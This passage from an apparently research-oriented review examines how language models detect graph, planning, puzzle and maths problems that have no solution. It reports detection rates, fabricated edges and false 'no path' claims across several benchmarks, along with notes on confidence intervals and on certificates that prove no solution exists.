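Requiring the model to give a closed set also exposes every false claim that no path exists, because a solvable instance has no such set. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) describes 20 cases in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered that there was no path although one existed. In 15 of them, the model had left out an outgoing edge that it had stated earlier. If it had been required to list the nodes it had reached, a checker would have found the missing edge leading out of the list.

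Asking for a closed set reveals to the model that there may be no path and what a proof would look like, so the results aren't comparable with those from a plain request for a path. A model may also find the right set of 50 nodes but leave one out when copying it. It is therefore better to report two detection rates, one for all correct declarations and one for those with a valid closed set. The difference between them will include both guesses and errors in writing out the set. The size of the set also matters, since a set containing only the start node takes almost no searching to find.

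Hamiltonian problems have no equally simple certificate. A satisfiability solver can produce a proof that no solution exists, and *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a format that a small program can check without any searching, because each step names the earlier rules it relies on. Its example has four rules about two statements, x and y:

1. x or y is true.
2. x is true or y is false.
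3. x is false or y is true.
4. x or y is false.

If x were false, rule 1 would make y true and rule 2 would then fail, so x must be true. Rule 3 then makes y true, so rule 4 fails. No assignment of true and false satisfies all four rules. A proof that a graph has no Hamiltonian path works the same way but can be extremely long. A test could reasonably ask for a proof only where the graph has a short one, and otherwise accept a statement that no path exists.

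### How much can ten graphs show?

Agrawal and colleagues used ten infeasible graphs in each setting. A score of 0 out of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate (the model's rate over all graphs of that kind) of up to about 31%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. A model with a true rate of p misses all ten graphs, if they are independent, with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. At p = 31% this is about 2.4%, just under the 2.5% that the interval allows on each side. If the model detected none of 100 graphs, the limit would fall to about 3.6%.

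The most common way of calculating error bars breaks down here. It estimates the standard error of an observed rate r on n questions as √(r(1 − r)/n), which is zero when r is zero, so the error bar vanishes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, ran simulations in which this method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which includes every true rate p that satisfies

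|r − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Because the standard error now depends on p and not on r, the interval doesn't shrink to zero width when the observed rate is zero. For 0 out of 10, it reaches 28%. The 31% above comes from the exact Clopper–Pearson method, which Bowyer and colleagues consider too cautious.

Several groups in UnsolvableQA contain 50 infeasible graphs. A model that detects 45 of the 50 in such a group has an observed rate of 90%, with a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 79% to 96%. The more common normal approximation gives 82% to 98%, and the exact method gives 78% to 97%. Under all three methods, 50 graphs are too few to distinguish a model that misses one infeasible graph in six from one that misses one in twenty.

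All these intervals assume that the questions are independent. Bowyer and colleagues show that the intervals become too narrow when questions come in clusters, such as several about the same passage of text. Asking about one graph under several renamings or prompts also creates clusters, as does repeating a question. Peng and colleagues, for example, average over four attempts at each maze and Hamiltonian problem. Four attempts at each of 50 graphs reduce the noise from the model's varying answers but not the noise from the choice of graphs, so an interval that treats the 200 attempts as 200 independent graphs would be too narrow.

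## What did the first tests find when models were asked for a path that did not exist?

In 2023 and 2024, three groups of researchers gave language models graph problems in which the path did not exist. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. Wang and colleagues mostly asked whether a path exists, as did a 2024 study that reused their questions. Agrawal and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in February 2024, asked for the path itself.

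### Asking whether two nodes are connected

Wang and colleagues' test collection, NLGraph, covers eight kinds of graph problem. Its standard version has 2,232 connectivity questions, which are about whether a path joins two nodes in an undirected graph of 5 to 35 nodes. In half of them, no path exists. The main model tested was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from late 2022. Without worked examples in the prompt, it answered 83.8% of the questions correctly on graphs of up to 10 nodes, 72.8% on graphs of 11 to 25 nodes and 63.4% on larger ones. With four worked examples, these figures rose to 93.8%, 83.8% and 76.6%.

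Each of these figures combines connected and unconnected pairs, so none of them is a detection rate. If half the tested pairs in the largest graphs are connected, an accuracy of 63.4% could mean a detection rate anywhere from 27% to 100%, depending on how many of the errors were on connected pairs.

The two special sets of 120 questions that Wang and colleagues built to expose guessing are more informative. In the clique set, no path joins any of the pairs, so accuracy there is a detection rate. In the chain set, a path joins every pair, so a wrong answer is a false infeasibility claim, unless the model gave no usable answer at all. The results for text-davinci-003 were:

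| Prompt | Missing paths detected (cliques) | Wrong answers about existing paths (chains) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 60.8% | 48.3% |
| Worked examples | 73.3% | 55.0% |
| Worked examples with written reasoning | 85.0% | 59.2% |
| The same, majority of five attempts | 83.3% | 55.8% |
| Request to reason step by step, no examples | 52.5% | 7.5% |

With written reasoning in the examples, the model leaned towards "no": it detected 85% of the missing paths but wrongly rejected 59% of the existing ones. With only a request to reason step by step, it leaned towards "yes" and failed to detect nearly half of the missing paths. An early model could therefore err heavily in either direction on a yes-or-no question, depending on the wording of the prompt. The large fall in performance that Wang and colleagues report also comes from the chains. On the cliques, accuracy was at most 14 percentage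 points lower than on ordinary questions.

NLGraph does not test what a model does when asked for a path that does not exist. Two of its tasks, shortest path and Hamiltonian path, require the model to find a path, but Wang and colleagues kept only graphs that contain the requested path.

A few printed responses show that a model can invent a path even when asked only whether one exists. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only 19 sample problems because of the cost. The first asks whether a path joins nodes 4 and 5 in a graph with seven nodes, numbered 0 to 6, and two-way edges. One edge joins nodes 0 and 4, and the other seven all run among nodes 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. GPT-3.5 answered yes and gave the route 4→0→6→2→5. Three of the four steps follow real edges, but the graph has no edge between 0 and 6. GPT-4 answered no because node 4 connects only to node 0, which has no other connections.

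### Asking for a path across an infeasible grid

Agrawal and colleagues tested five models from 2023 or earlier: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude-2, Google's PaLM-2, and a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-2 that Nous Research had trained to follow instructions. Each model received ten kinds of problem, with every graph given as an adjacency matrix. Four kinds use tree-like graphs, four use grids, and the other two are the Euler-walk question and finding a route through a given node. The infeasible one is Problem 2.4, which uses a directed grid whose random edge directions leave no path between opposite corners.

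Each problem except the Euler walk came in three versions: graphs of 5 to 15 nodes, graphs of 16 to 26 nodes, and graphs of the larger size with jumbled labels. The prompt contained zero, one or three worked examples, which makes nine settings with ten graphs in each. On Problem 2.4, a model scored a point for recognising that there was no path, with no partial credit. The scores out of ten, for zero, one and three examples in that order, were:

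| Model | About 10 nodes | About 20 nodes | About 20 nodes, jumbled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3, 3, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 9, 6 |
| Claude-2 | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 3, 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Llama-2 | 1, 8, 0 | 0, 0, – | 0, 0, – |
| PaLM-2 | 0, 0, 0 | –, –, – | –, –, – |

Llama-2 has dashes because three examples of the larger size didn't fit into its prompt, and PaLM-2 has them because it answered the larger problems only with a general statement that it couldn't solve them. Agrawal and colleagues rightly didn't count this admission of inability as a correct "no path".

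The paper makes two claims that seem to conflict. One is that all models "consistently fail" to recognise that no solution is possible, even with worked examples. The other is that GPT-4 and Claude-2 have some ability to do so, which improves with examples. The first is about how low the scores are and the second about how they change, but "consistently" is too strong for GPT-4, which recognised 41 of its 90 infeasible grids. Claude-2 recognised 15 and GPT-3.5 recognised 3. Without examples, the first claim fits every model except GPT-4, because the other four gave only one correct answer between them, which came from Llama-2.

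Only Claude-2 clearly improved when given examples. Its total score across the three versions rose from 0 out of 30 without examples to 5 with one example and 10 with three, and its score rose in every version. If the responses were independent, a gap as large as the one between 0 and 10 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. GPT-4 scored 11, 16 and 14, and those differences could easily be chance. Almost all of its gain came from the jumbled graphs, since it scored 7, 7 and 8 out of 20 on the other two versions combined.

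The examples helped, which is odd because every worked example ended in a path. A model that copied their form would have been more likely to write a path. Agrawal and colleagues call the result surprising and don't explain it. They also found that even strong models sometimes mistook an example for the question and solved it instead, which could only have lowered the score on Problem 2.4.

### How much the scores can bear

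The most striking scores in the table are the least reliable. Llama-2 scored 8 out of 10 with one example, but the scores on either side in the same row are 1 and 0. In the same setting, it solved none of the ten directed grids that did have a path, so it probably was not searching the infeasible ones properly. GPT-4's 9 out of 10 has a similar problem. On jumbled grids, GPT-4 recognised 19 of 30 infeasible instances but found the cheapest route on none of the 30 solvable ones. If it also wrongly answered "no path" on many of the solvable grids, the 19 would be little evidence that it could tell when a path was missing. The scores don't show how often this happened, but GPT-4 earned some partial credit on the solvable grids, so at least some of its responses there were routes.

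Each setting had ten graphs, so even results as far apart as 4 out of 10 and 9 out of 10 have overlapping 95% Wilson intervals (17% to 69% and 60% to 98%).

GPT-4 could also have reached its usual score of three or four out of ten just by noticing a row or column of zeros in the matrix, which shows that the start or target is cut off. At least four in ten of these grids should have a cut-off start or target, so a model could score that well while missing every other case. Agrawal and colleagues don't report which grids GPT-4 got right, so this is only a possibility.

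The researchers marked the responses by hand because the models wrote their answers in different formats. Marking a route requires little judgement, but a response to an infeasible grid can be vaguer, such as "there is no direct path, but one could go through C". The paper gives no rule for such cases. With only ten graphs, one borderline decision changes a score by ten percentage points.

The wording of the request also matters. Agrawal and colleagues print prompts for several of their problems, but not for Problem 2.4. In the closest one, for a solvable directed grid with weighted edges, they ask for the least-cost path as a sequence of nodes, without mentioning that there might be no path or how to report that. If the prompt for Problem 2.4 followed the same pattern, a correct answer required the model to reject the question and ignore the format instruction. In that case, the scores measure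 whether a model would volunteer that no path exists, not whether it could say so when asked directly.

### The "positive response bias"

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that language models have a "positive response bias", meaning that they tend to give some solution rather than report that there is none. They attribute this to a flaw in training that leads models to give wrong responses rather than empty ones, though they ran no training experiments to test the idea.

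The bias is a natural explanation for the score of 0 out of 60 for Claude-2 and GPT-3.5 without examples. But the scores only measure whether a model recognised that a grid was infeasible, so a response that stated no conclusion would score zero, just as a fabricated path would. Agrawal and colleagues report that Llama-2 and PaLM-2 often described a suitable algorithm without giving a solution, especially when the prompt had no examples. They read the responses and describe the models as giving wrong solutions, but they don't publish how many of the failures were paths with invented edges.

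The solvable grids put the low scores in a different light. Over the nine settings, GPT-4 got these totals:

| Grid problem | Correct out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Shortest path, two-way edges | 12 |
| Least-cost path, two-way edges | 11 |
| Least-cost path, directed edges | 8 |
| No path exists, directed edges | 41 |

GPT-4 did far better on the infeasible grids than on any of the solvable ones, and so did Claude-2, with 15 correct against at most 8. The comparison isn't quite fair, because on a solvable grid the models had to give the single best route in full, and a valid but longer route scored nothing. Still, these models were bad at grids in general. They may have failed on Problem 2.4 as much because they couldn't search a matrix as because they were reluctant to say "none", and the test can't separate the two.

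The Euler-walk question was meant to be answered with true or false, and Agrawal and colleagues say that models tended to answer "yes" here too. That tendency can explain only some of the scores. If half of the ten graphs had such a walk, always answering "yes" would score 5. GPT-3.5 scored 1 with one worked example, so it would have failed on at least four of the five graphs where "yes" was correct.

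### PathCompare

Agrawal and colleagues thought the models' main weakness was failing to explore alternatives. In their view, a model that writes its answer straight away commits to one route and can't go back to compare it with others. Their remedy, PathCompare, adds one line to the prompt that begins "Let's list down all the possible paths", then names the two nodes and proposes comparing the costs. Once the model has listed several routes, it only has to pick the one with the lowest cost.

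They tried this prompt on the smallest graphs with GPT-4, Claude-2 and GPT-3.5. By their count, accuracy rose on six of the eight tree and grid problems for GPT-4 and on five for each of the other two models. The gains were largest where there were several routes to compare. On tree-like graphs with weighted edges, GPT-4 went from 8 correct answers out of 30 to 20. The prompt could also lower accuracy when there were no alternative routes. GPT-3.5 fell from 26 correct answers out of 30 to zero on a simple chain of nodes, the easiest problem in the set.

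An infeasible grid gives a model even less to compare, because a correct list of paths from start to target would be empty. The added line implies that the list will have entries. In the six-node example used earlier, a model that works step by step through A→B→C has to list something, and A→B→C→D→E→F looks like an entry. For this reason, Agrawal and colleagues name Problem 2.4 as a limitation and say that PathCompare strengthens the positive response bias.

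Their scores support this less clearly than the wording suggests. They also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The totals on the small infeasible grids, out of 30, were:

| Model | Standard prompt | Chain of thought | PathCompare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10 | 21 | 10 |
| Claude-2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

GPT-4 scored the same with PathCompare as with the standard prompt, and GPT-3.5's score could not fall because it was already zero. Only Claude-2's score fell, from 4 to 0, which chance could explain. PathCompare does look worse than chain of thought, with which GPT-4 recognised twice as many infeasible grids. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because if the two prompts were equally good and the responses independent, a gap this large would arise in about one in a hundred comparisons.

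Although Agrawal and colleagues say that chain of thought has almost no effect on graph problems, it had a large effect for GPT-4 on Problem 2.4. This may be the most interesting result in their paper. It is also the most relevant to later reasoning models, which write such chains without being asked.

Listing every path is an inefficient way to show that none exists. A breadth-first search visits each node at most once, whereas the number of possible routes grows rapidly with the size of the graph. If all edges run both ways, a three-by-three grid has 12 corner-to-corner routes that never revisit a node, a four-by-four grid has 184 and a five-by-five grid has 8,512. One-way edges reduce these numbers, but a model that lists paths still has to follow many partial routes to their dead ends.

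### Edges invented to join unconnected nodes

*GUNDAM* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest descriptions of models inventing edges, though it is mainly about training small models on correct written solutions to graph problems. Its questions come from NLGraph, so the connectivity graphs are undirected and the prompt asks only whether a path exists. For comparison, it also tests GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in versions from November 2023 and January 2024, and two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

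In one of the two connectivity cases shown in detail, no path joins the two nodes. GPT-4 and the specially trained model answered correctly. GPT-3.5 answered that there was a path, using an edge between nodes 6 and 4 that the graph doesn't have, and Vicuna-7B made up an edge between 6 and 5. Ouyang and colleagues also looked at GPT-3.5's other errors and found that it tends to make up edges to connect two nodes when no path exists. They give no count, so this is an informed impression. But it matches the made-up 0–6 edge in Wang and colleagues' sample, and it describes what the model wrote, which Agrawal and colleagues' scores do not.

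In the other case, a path does exist and all the models answered yes, but Vicuna-7B's reasoning included an edge from node 17 to node 16 that isn't in the graph. This response still counts as correct on a yes-or-no question. Accuracy scores on connectivity questions can therefore miss invented edges, and a model may invent them whether or not the requested path exists.

A third example comes from a different task, maximum flow, which asks how much can be sent through a directed network whose edges have limited capacities. GPT-4 sent flow from node 5 to node 6 and then to node 8, but the edge between 6 and 8 runs from 8 to 6. This is the same mistake as following D→C backwards in the six-node example. GPT-4 could have used a valid route from 5 to 8 through node 0 instead.

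GPT-4's results differed greatly between tests that asked whether a path existed and tests that asked for one. Ouyang and colleagues report that it correctly answered 98.2% of 56 connectivity questions on graphs of 5 to 10 nodes, so it overlooked at most one missing path. On Agrawal and colleagues' smallest grids, of 5 to 15 nodes, GPT-4 recognised only 10 of 30 infeasible instances with the standard prompt. The kind of request may explain the difference, but the connectivity questions also had two-way edges, listed the edges instead of giving a matrix, and may have gone to a different version of GPT-4. None of these early tests gave one model the same infeasible graph with both kinds of request, so they can't show whether the request caused the difference.

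## Do reasoning models recognise that no solution exists?

OpenAI released the reasoning model o1-preview in September 2024. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) write in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that it came with the claim that it could accurately identify unsolvable problems. They tested this claim on Blocksworld, a standard problem in automated planning.

### Blocks that can't be stacked as asked

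In Blocksworld, a hand moves one block at a time, and the goal specifies which blocks should rest on which. Like other planning problems, this is path-finding on a directed graph, with arrangements of blocks as nodes and legal moves as edges. Not counting states in which the hand is holding a block, three blocks have 13 arrangements (one with all three on the table, six with a stack of two and a single block, and six with a stack of three), and five blocks have 501.

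Valmeekam and colleagues took 100 problems with three to five blocks and made each goal impossible by adding one condition of the form "block x is on block y". For example, if the goal was to have A on B and B on C, the added condition could be C on A, which would put every block above itself.

These problems are infeasible for a different reason from the earlier six-node example, where F exists but A can't reach it. In Blocksworld, every arrangement is reachable from every other, because any stacks can be taken apart and rebuilt in any other arrangement. An unsolvable goal must therefore be one that no arrangement satisfies, like a request for a path from A to a node that isn't in the graph. A solver can discover this by reading the goal carefully, without searching.

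Even so, o1-preview usually missed it. Valmeekam and colleagues also ran a version in which random strings replaced the meaningful words, so that the model couldn't rely on what it had read about stacking blocks. The responses were:

| Response to an unsolvable problem | Blocksworld | Blocksworld with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Declared it unsolvable | 27% | 16% |
| Gave an empty plan without explanation | 19% | 5% |
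| Gave a full plan, which had to be wrong | 54% | 79% |

Poor planning ability doesn't explain the 54%, because o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems of the same size. Valmeekam and colleagues marked the empty plans as wrong, since an empty plan is correct only if the blocks already meet the goal. Counting them as detections would raise the rate on ordinary Blocksworld to 46%.

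A wrong plan may consist entirely of legal moves and still miss part of the goal, so it isn't necessarily a fabricated path. Valmeekam and colleagues don't say how many of the plans contained an illegal move.

Each version had 100 problems, so the fall in detection from 27% to 16% could be chance, but the rise in wrong plans from 54% to 79% is too large to be chance. The random strings may not be the only cause, since only that version's prompt contained a worked example.

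Some of the wrong plans came with a justification. In two of them, o1-preview changed the meaning of the goal so that the problem had a solution. In one, it argued that a condition should count at the end because it had been true at some point during the plan. In the other, it said that A was on C because A was on B and B was on C. Valmeekam and colleagues had switched from ordinary English to a formal planning language to rule out this kind of reinterpretation.

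The results were still an advance. Valmeekam and colleagues report that earlier models generally declared none of the problems impossible, even those that were. o1-preview sometimes recognised impossible problems, though on the version with random strings it also sometimes declared solvable problems impossible.

### Hamiltonian paths and mazes

By late 2025, the best models did far better. The table below gives Peng and colleagues' results on the graph problems in UnsolvableQA for models that had not received the researchers' own training. Each cell shows accuracy on solvable problems, then the detection rate, both in per cent.

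| Model | Hamiltonian path | Hamiltonian cycle | Easy mazes | Hard mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 / 90 | 100 / 98 | 99 / 94.6 | 96 / 91 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84 / 96 | 83.5 / 94 | 100 / 98.9 | 98 / 98 |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 50 / 86 | 8.3 / 82 | 95 / 100 | 86 / 94 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37 / 56.5 | 37.5 / 57 | 32.7 / 55.6 | 13.3 / 64.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14 / 33 | 22.9 / 28 | 0 / 85.6 | 0 / 80 |
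| Llama3-8B-Distill | 14 / 0 | 27.1 / 2 | 1 / 44.7 | 0 / 52 |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek's V3.2 detected between 91% and 100% of the impossible mazes. Unlike many earlier models, they had the advantage of being offered "unsolvable" as an answer, so they didn't have to reject the terms of the request.

Models often rank differently on solving feasible problems and recognising infeasible ones. Gemini 3 Pro solved every Hamiltonian path problem that had a solution but missed 10% of those that didn't, while DeepSeek-V3.2 solved fewer and missed only 4%. That group had only 50 infeasible graphs, so the difference in misses is about three graphs and could be due to chance. Across all four groups, however, Gemini 3 Pro missed about 20 of 294 infeasible instances and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed about 8. If the two models were equally good at recognising infeasible instances and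 their responses were independent, a gap that large would arise in about one comparison in fifty. Gemini 3 Pro still solved more of the 298 solvable instances, about 293 compared with about 280 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

### When do the two scores show recognition?

Without the false-claim rate, a high detection rate may only reflect a habit of answering "unsolvable", but the table puts a limit on that rate. A response to a solvable problem can't be both a correct solution and a false claim that none exists. If solvable accuracy is S per cent, the rate of false claims is therefore at most 100 − S. With a detection rate of U per cent, it follows that

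detection rate − false-claim rate ≥ S + U − 100.

If the right-hand side is above zero, the model must have answered "unsolvable" more often to unsolvable problems than to solvable ones. For GPT-5.1 on the hard mazes, the right-hand side is 86 + 94 − 100 = 80 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the model recognises when a maze has no solution, whatever the missing figures are.

On Hamiltonian cycles, GPT-5.1 solved 8.3% of the solvable graphs and detected 82% of the unsolvable ones. The sum 8.3 + 82 − 100 = −9.7 is negative, so these rates don't show that it can tell the two apart. A model that declared 82% of all graphs unsolvable at random would have the same detection rate, and it could match the 8.3% by solving about half of the solvable graphs it attempted. GPT-5.1 answered "beyond my capabilities" to only about 2% of the cycle problems, so nearly all its failures on solvable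 graphs were wrong cycles, false claims that no cycle exists, or unreadable answers. The published figures don't give the share of each.

S + U − 100 is positive for Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 in all four groups, and for GPT-5.1 in every group except Hamiltonian cycles. It is negative in all four groups for the two Qwen models and the Llama model. These smaller models may have recognised some infeasible instances, but their scores don't establish that they did.

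The small models don't share a single tendency either. Llama3-8B-Distill detected none of the infeasible Hamiltonian path problems but about half of the impossible mazes. It answered "beyond my capabilities" to 34% of the Hamiltonian path problems, so some of its failures may have been admissions of inability. GPT-5.1 is uneven too. On Hitori, the number-grid puzzle in the same test set, it detected only 12% of the unsolvable puzzles and solved 6% of the solvable ones.

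### A puzzle whose graph falls into two halves

Peng and colleagues also tested the models on the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame with one empty square. Each arrangement is a node and each slide is an edge. The graph has 9! = 362,880 nodes and splits into two halves of 181,440 nodes with no edges between them. If the start and target are in different halves, no sequence of slides can reach the target.

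This can be proved without searching 181,440 arrangements. The proof uses the number of pairs of tiles in which the larger number comes first, reading row by row and skipping the empty square. Sliding a tile sideways leaves the reading order unchanged. Sliding it up or down moves it past exactly two other tiles, so the count changes by 2 or stays the same. No move changes whether the count is even or odd, so a target with an odd count is unreachable from a start with an even one. The arrangements with an even count form a closed set defined by one short rule.

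The results were:

| Model | Solvable accuracy | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.6% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 28.9% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.2% | 79% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.8% | 0% |

For the three large models, S + U − 100 is between about 19 and 41, so all of them could tell the two kinds of puzzle apart to some extent. They were much better at detecting an impossible puzzle than at solving a possible one, likely because the counting rule is well known and takes a few lines to apply, while a solution can take as many as 31 slides. A model that uses the rule has a valid proof, but its success is not evidence that it could show by searching that no path exists.

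Qwen3-4B shows the opposite pattern. It solved about a fifth of the solvable puzzles and never recognised an unsolvable one, although it answered "unsolvable" to more than half of the infeasible Hamiltonian problems and mazes.

### Contradictions in mathematics

The models that did well on mazes did much worse on contradictory competition problems. In UnsolvableQA's mathematics group, Gemini 3 Pro solved 95% of the solvable problems but detected only 21.2% of the unsolvable ones, or about 10 of 47. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 85% and detected 40.3%, and GPT-5.1 solved 61.7% and detected 42.5%. The three models' ranking on solving problems is the reverse of their ranking on detecting unsolvable ones.

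One of Peng and colleagues' printed cases suggests why these problems are so easy to miss. It defines N as the greatest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1, and asks for Q + R, where Q and R are the quotient and remainder when N is divided by 1,000. These conditions give an answer of 699, because N is 5694, Q is 5 and R is 694. But the problem also states that N and Q + R leave the same remainder when divided by 7, which is false because 5694 leaves 3 and 699 leaves 6.

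A solver who overlooks the extra condition reaches 699 without meeting any obstacle, since the contradiction in a mathematics problem may lie in a condition that the calculation never uses. DeepSeek-V3.2 checked the condition in this case and correctly answered "unsolvable". In a maze with no route to the exit, a solver who follows the rules can't reach it, and the search itself shows that no path exists once there are no unexplored places left to go.

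Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SOOHAK*, found similar weakness on 99 flawed problems, which mathematicians had submitted for a new benchmark and reviewers had rejected. Some contain contradictions, but others lack a necessary assumption or have more than one answer, so the set is broader than problems with no solution. A model gets credit only if it identifies the flaw. None of the eleven models tested reached 50% on average over three attempts:

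| Model | Flaws identified | Hard research-level problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.5% | 9.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.8% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.4% | 30.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7% | 8.0% |

GLM-5, an open model from China, identified the most flaws but solved fewer than a third as many of the hard problems as Gemini 3 Pro. It found the flaw in 73 of the 99 problems at least once in three attempts, but its average was only 49.5%. So on many problems it identified the flaw in some attempts and answered as if there were none in others.

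According to The Decoder's news report *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems*, the share of problems solved rose almost linearly with model size and reasoning length, but recognition of flawed problems did not improve comparably. This fits the example above, since more time helps a model finish a calculation, but the model may never return to a condition it didn't need.

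### Plain directed reachability

Reasoning greatly improved performance on plain reachability. In tests by Tomlinson and colleagues, GPT-5.2 fell to chance level on the larger graphs with reasoning switched off, but was nearly perfect on graphs of up to 101 nodes with reasoning set to low, medium or high. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro also did much better with reasoning, though it used many more tokens (the words and word fragments that a model writes).

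Tomlinson and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for solvable and infeasible graphs. But half of the graphs at each size are infeasible, so an overall accuracy of 98%, for example, would mean that the model recognised at least 96% of the infeasible graphs, even if every error were on one of them. GPT-5.2's near-perfect scores therefore show that it recognised almost all the infeasible graphs. The chance-level scores without reasoning could result from any detection rate.

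This is the most direct evidence that a reasoning model can recognise the absence of a directed path, but it has two limits. Tomlinson and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question, so they didn't test whether GPT-5.2 would say that no path exists when asked to produce one. They also built the graphs in a way that would let a model answer correctly while ignoring the direction of every edge.

Tomlinson and colleagues also prove that the number of reasoning tokens needed to decide reachability must grow at least in proportion to the number of edges. The proof assumes that a language model can take in only a limited amount of information from the input each time it writes a token. Consistent with this result, the number of reasoning tokens GPT-5.2 used grew roughly in line with the size of the graph.

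In a further experiment, they switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked it to write its steps in the answer. With a limit of 50 or 100 words, it recovered only part of the lost accuracy, but with 200 words its accuracy was nearly perfect even on graphs with 101 nodes. In an infeasible graph of that size, the half that contains the start has 50 nodes, so 50 words would be enough for little more than a list of them.

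### Two correct answers, one complete proof

Tomlinson and colleagues print two of these written searches on infeasible graphs with 25 nodes. Both end in the correct answer, but only one contains a full proof. Readers can check this because of how the graphs are built. The half containing the start node has 12 nodes and 37 edges, none of which lead out of it.

For one graph, the prompt told GPT-5.2 to carry out a breadth-first or depth-first search. The model started at node 16, listed the outgoing edges of each node it visited, and stopped after 12 nodes without reaching node 13. It listed 37 edges, exactly the number that half of the graph should have. Every edge leads to one of the 12 nodes, so the response shows that node 13 can't be reached from node 16.

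For the other graph, the prompt told GPT-5.2 only to think step by step. It searched from node 23 without a clear order, returned to several nodes, and also worked backwards from the target, node 11. It then correctly concluded that node 11 was unreachable. The response includes all 12 nodes in the half of the graph containing the start, but only 34 of the 37 edges, and it leaves out where the edges from node 21 lead. If one of them had led to node 11, the same response would have been wrong.

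Both responses would get full marks on a yes-or-no test. Two printed examples can't show how common incomplete searches are, and GPT-5.2's internal reasoning, which isn't visible, may be more systematic than its written response. Models that can write and run code could leave the search to a program. A correct "no path" would then be evidence that the model chose a suitable tool, not that it could carry out the search in writing.

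### Longer searches with newer models

A test from October 2026 had less favourable results. Tran and Saparov (2026), in *GraphNIAH*, gave eight models long texts describing scientific papers and their references, then asked whether a chain of citations connected one paper to another. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and three from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series. A chain could follow citations in either direction, so the task was undirected reachability.

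Each text contains two separate groups of connected papers, along with unrelated material such as essays or computer code. If the answer is yes, both papers belong to the same group. If it is no, they belong to different groups. Tran and Saparov made shortcuts difficult with the following method:

1. Choose a depth k, the number of papers on the path from start to target, counting both ends.
2. Build a chain of 3k − 2 papers in each group. The middle third is the path from start to target, and the outer thirds are false trails, one leading away from each end.
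3. Add further papers as side branches without creating any loops or links between the groups.

At a depth of 32, the path has 31 steps and each group has a chain of at least 94 papers. To establish that the target is unreachable, a model has to search the whole group containing either the start or the target.

At depths of 16 and 32, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than random guessing, mostly because they answered "no". Tran and Saparov don't report this for the three Gemini models they tested. More reasoning effort didn't reliably improve accuracy.

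This doesn't contradict GPT-5.2's near-perfect scores, because the tasks differ. Tomlinson and colleagues' prompts contain a bare list of edges, while Tran and Saparov's embed the connections in long passages of text. Path lengths also differ. A solvable graph with 101 nodes and 303 edges has three outgoing edges per node on average, so a search can reach about 3⁴ = 81 nodes at the fourth step if few of them repeat. Most targets are therefore only a few steps away, compared with 31 at the greatest depth in GraphNIAH.

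On infeasible instances alone, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models would have looked excellent at these depths, because they answered "no" so often.

Another of Tran and Saparov's tasks, which asks how many papers can be reached from a given one, comes closer to checking whether a model has completed a search. A model that has done so has found all of these papers and only has to count them. Four of the eight models never gave a correct number. A model could find every paper and then miscount, but this many failures make it doubtful that those four were completing their searches.

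Tran and Saparov suggest that models often stop searching before they reach the answer, even though the text contains every fact they need. These models answered "no", but a search that stops early only justifies answering "I could not find one".

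## Do models also say that no solution exists when one does?

They do, and recent models are no exception. In one set of 100 yes-or-no questions from Tran and Saparov's citation test, GPT-5.6 Luna answered "no" 84 times and a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters answered "no" 86 times. Their accuracy was 66% and 64%. If half of the pairs were connected, only one set of counts fits these figures:

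| Model | Unconnected pairs recognised | Connected pairs wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50 of 50 | 36 of 50 |

Both models would then have a detection rate of 100%, but only about 60% of their "no" answers would be correct, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Both models did much better on multiple-choice questions about reachability when the choices did not include a negative answer. With a negative answer included, they lost this advantage and wrote about half as many tokens. Tran and Saparov infer that these models stop searching earlier when they can answer "no".

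In older tests, OpenAI's o1-preview also sometimes declared solvable Blocksworld problems impossible. Peng and colleagues thought such false claims were a serious enough problem to penalise them in training.

### High detection rates from unfinished searches

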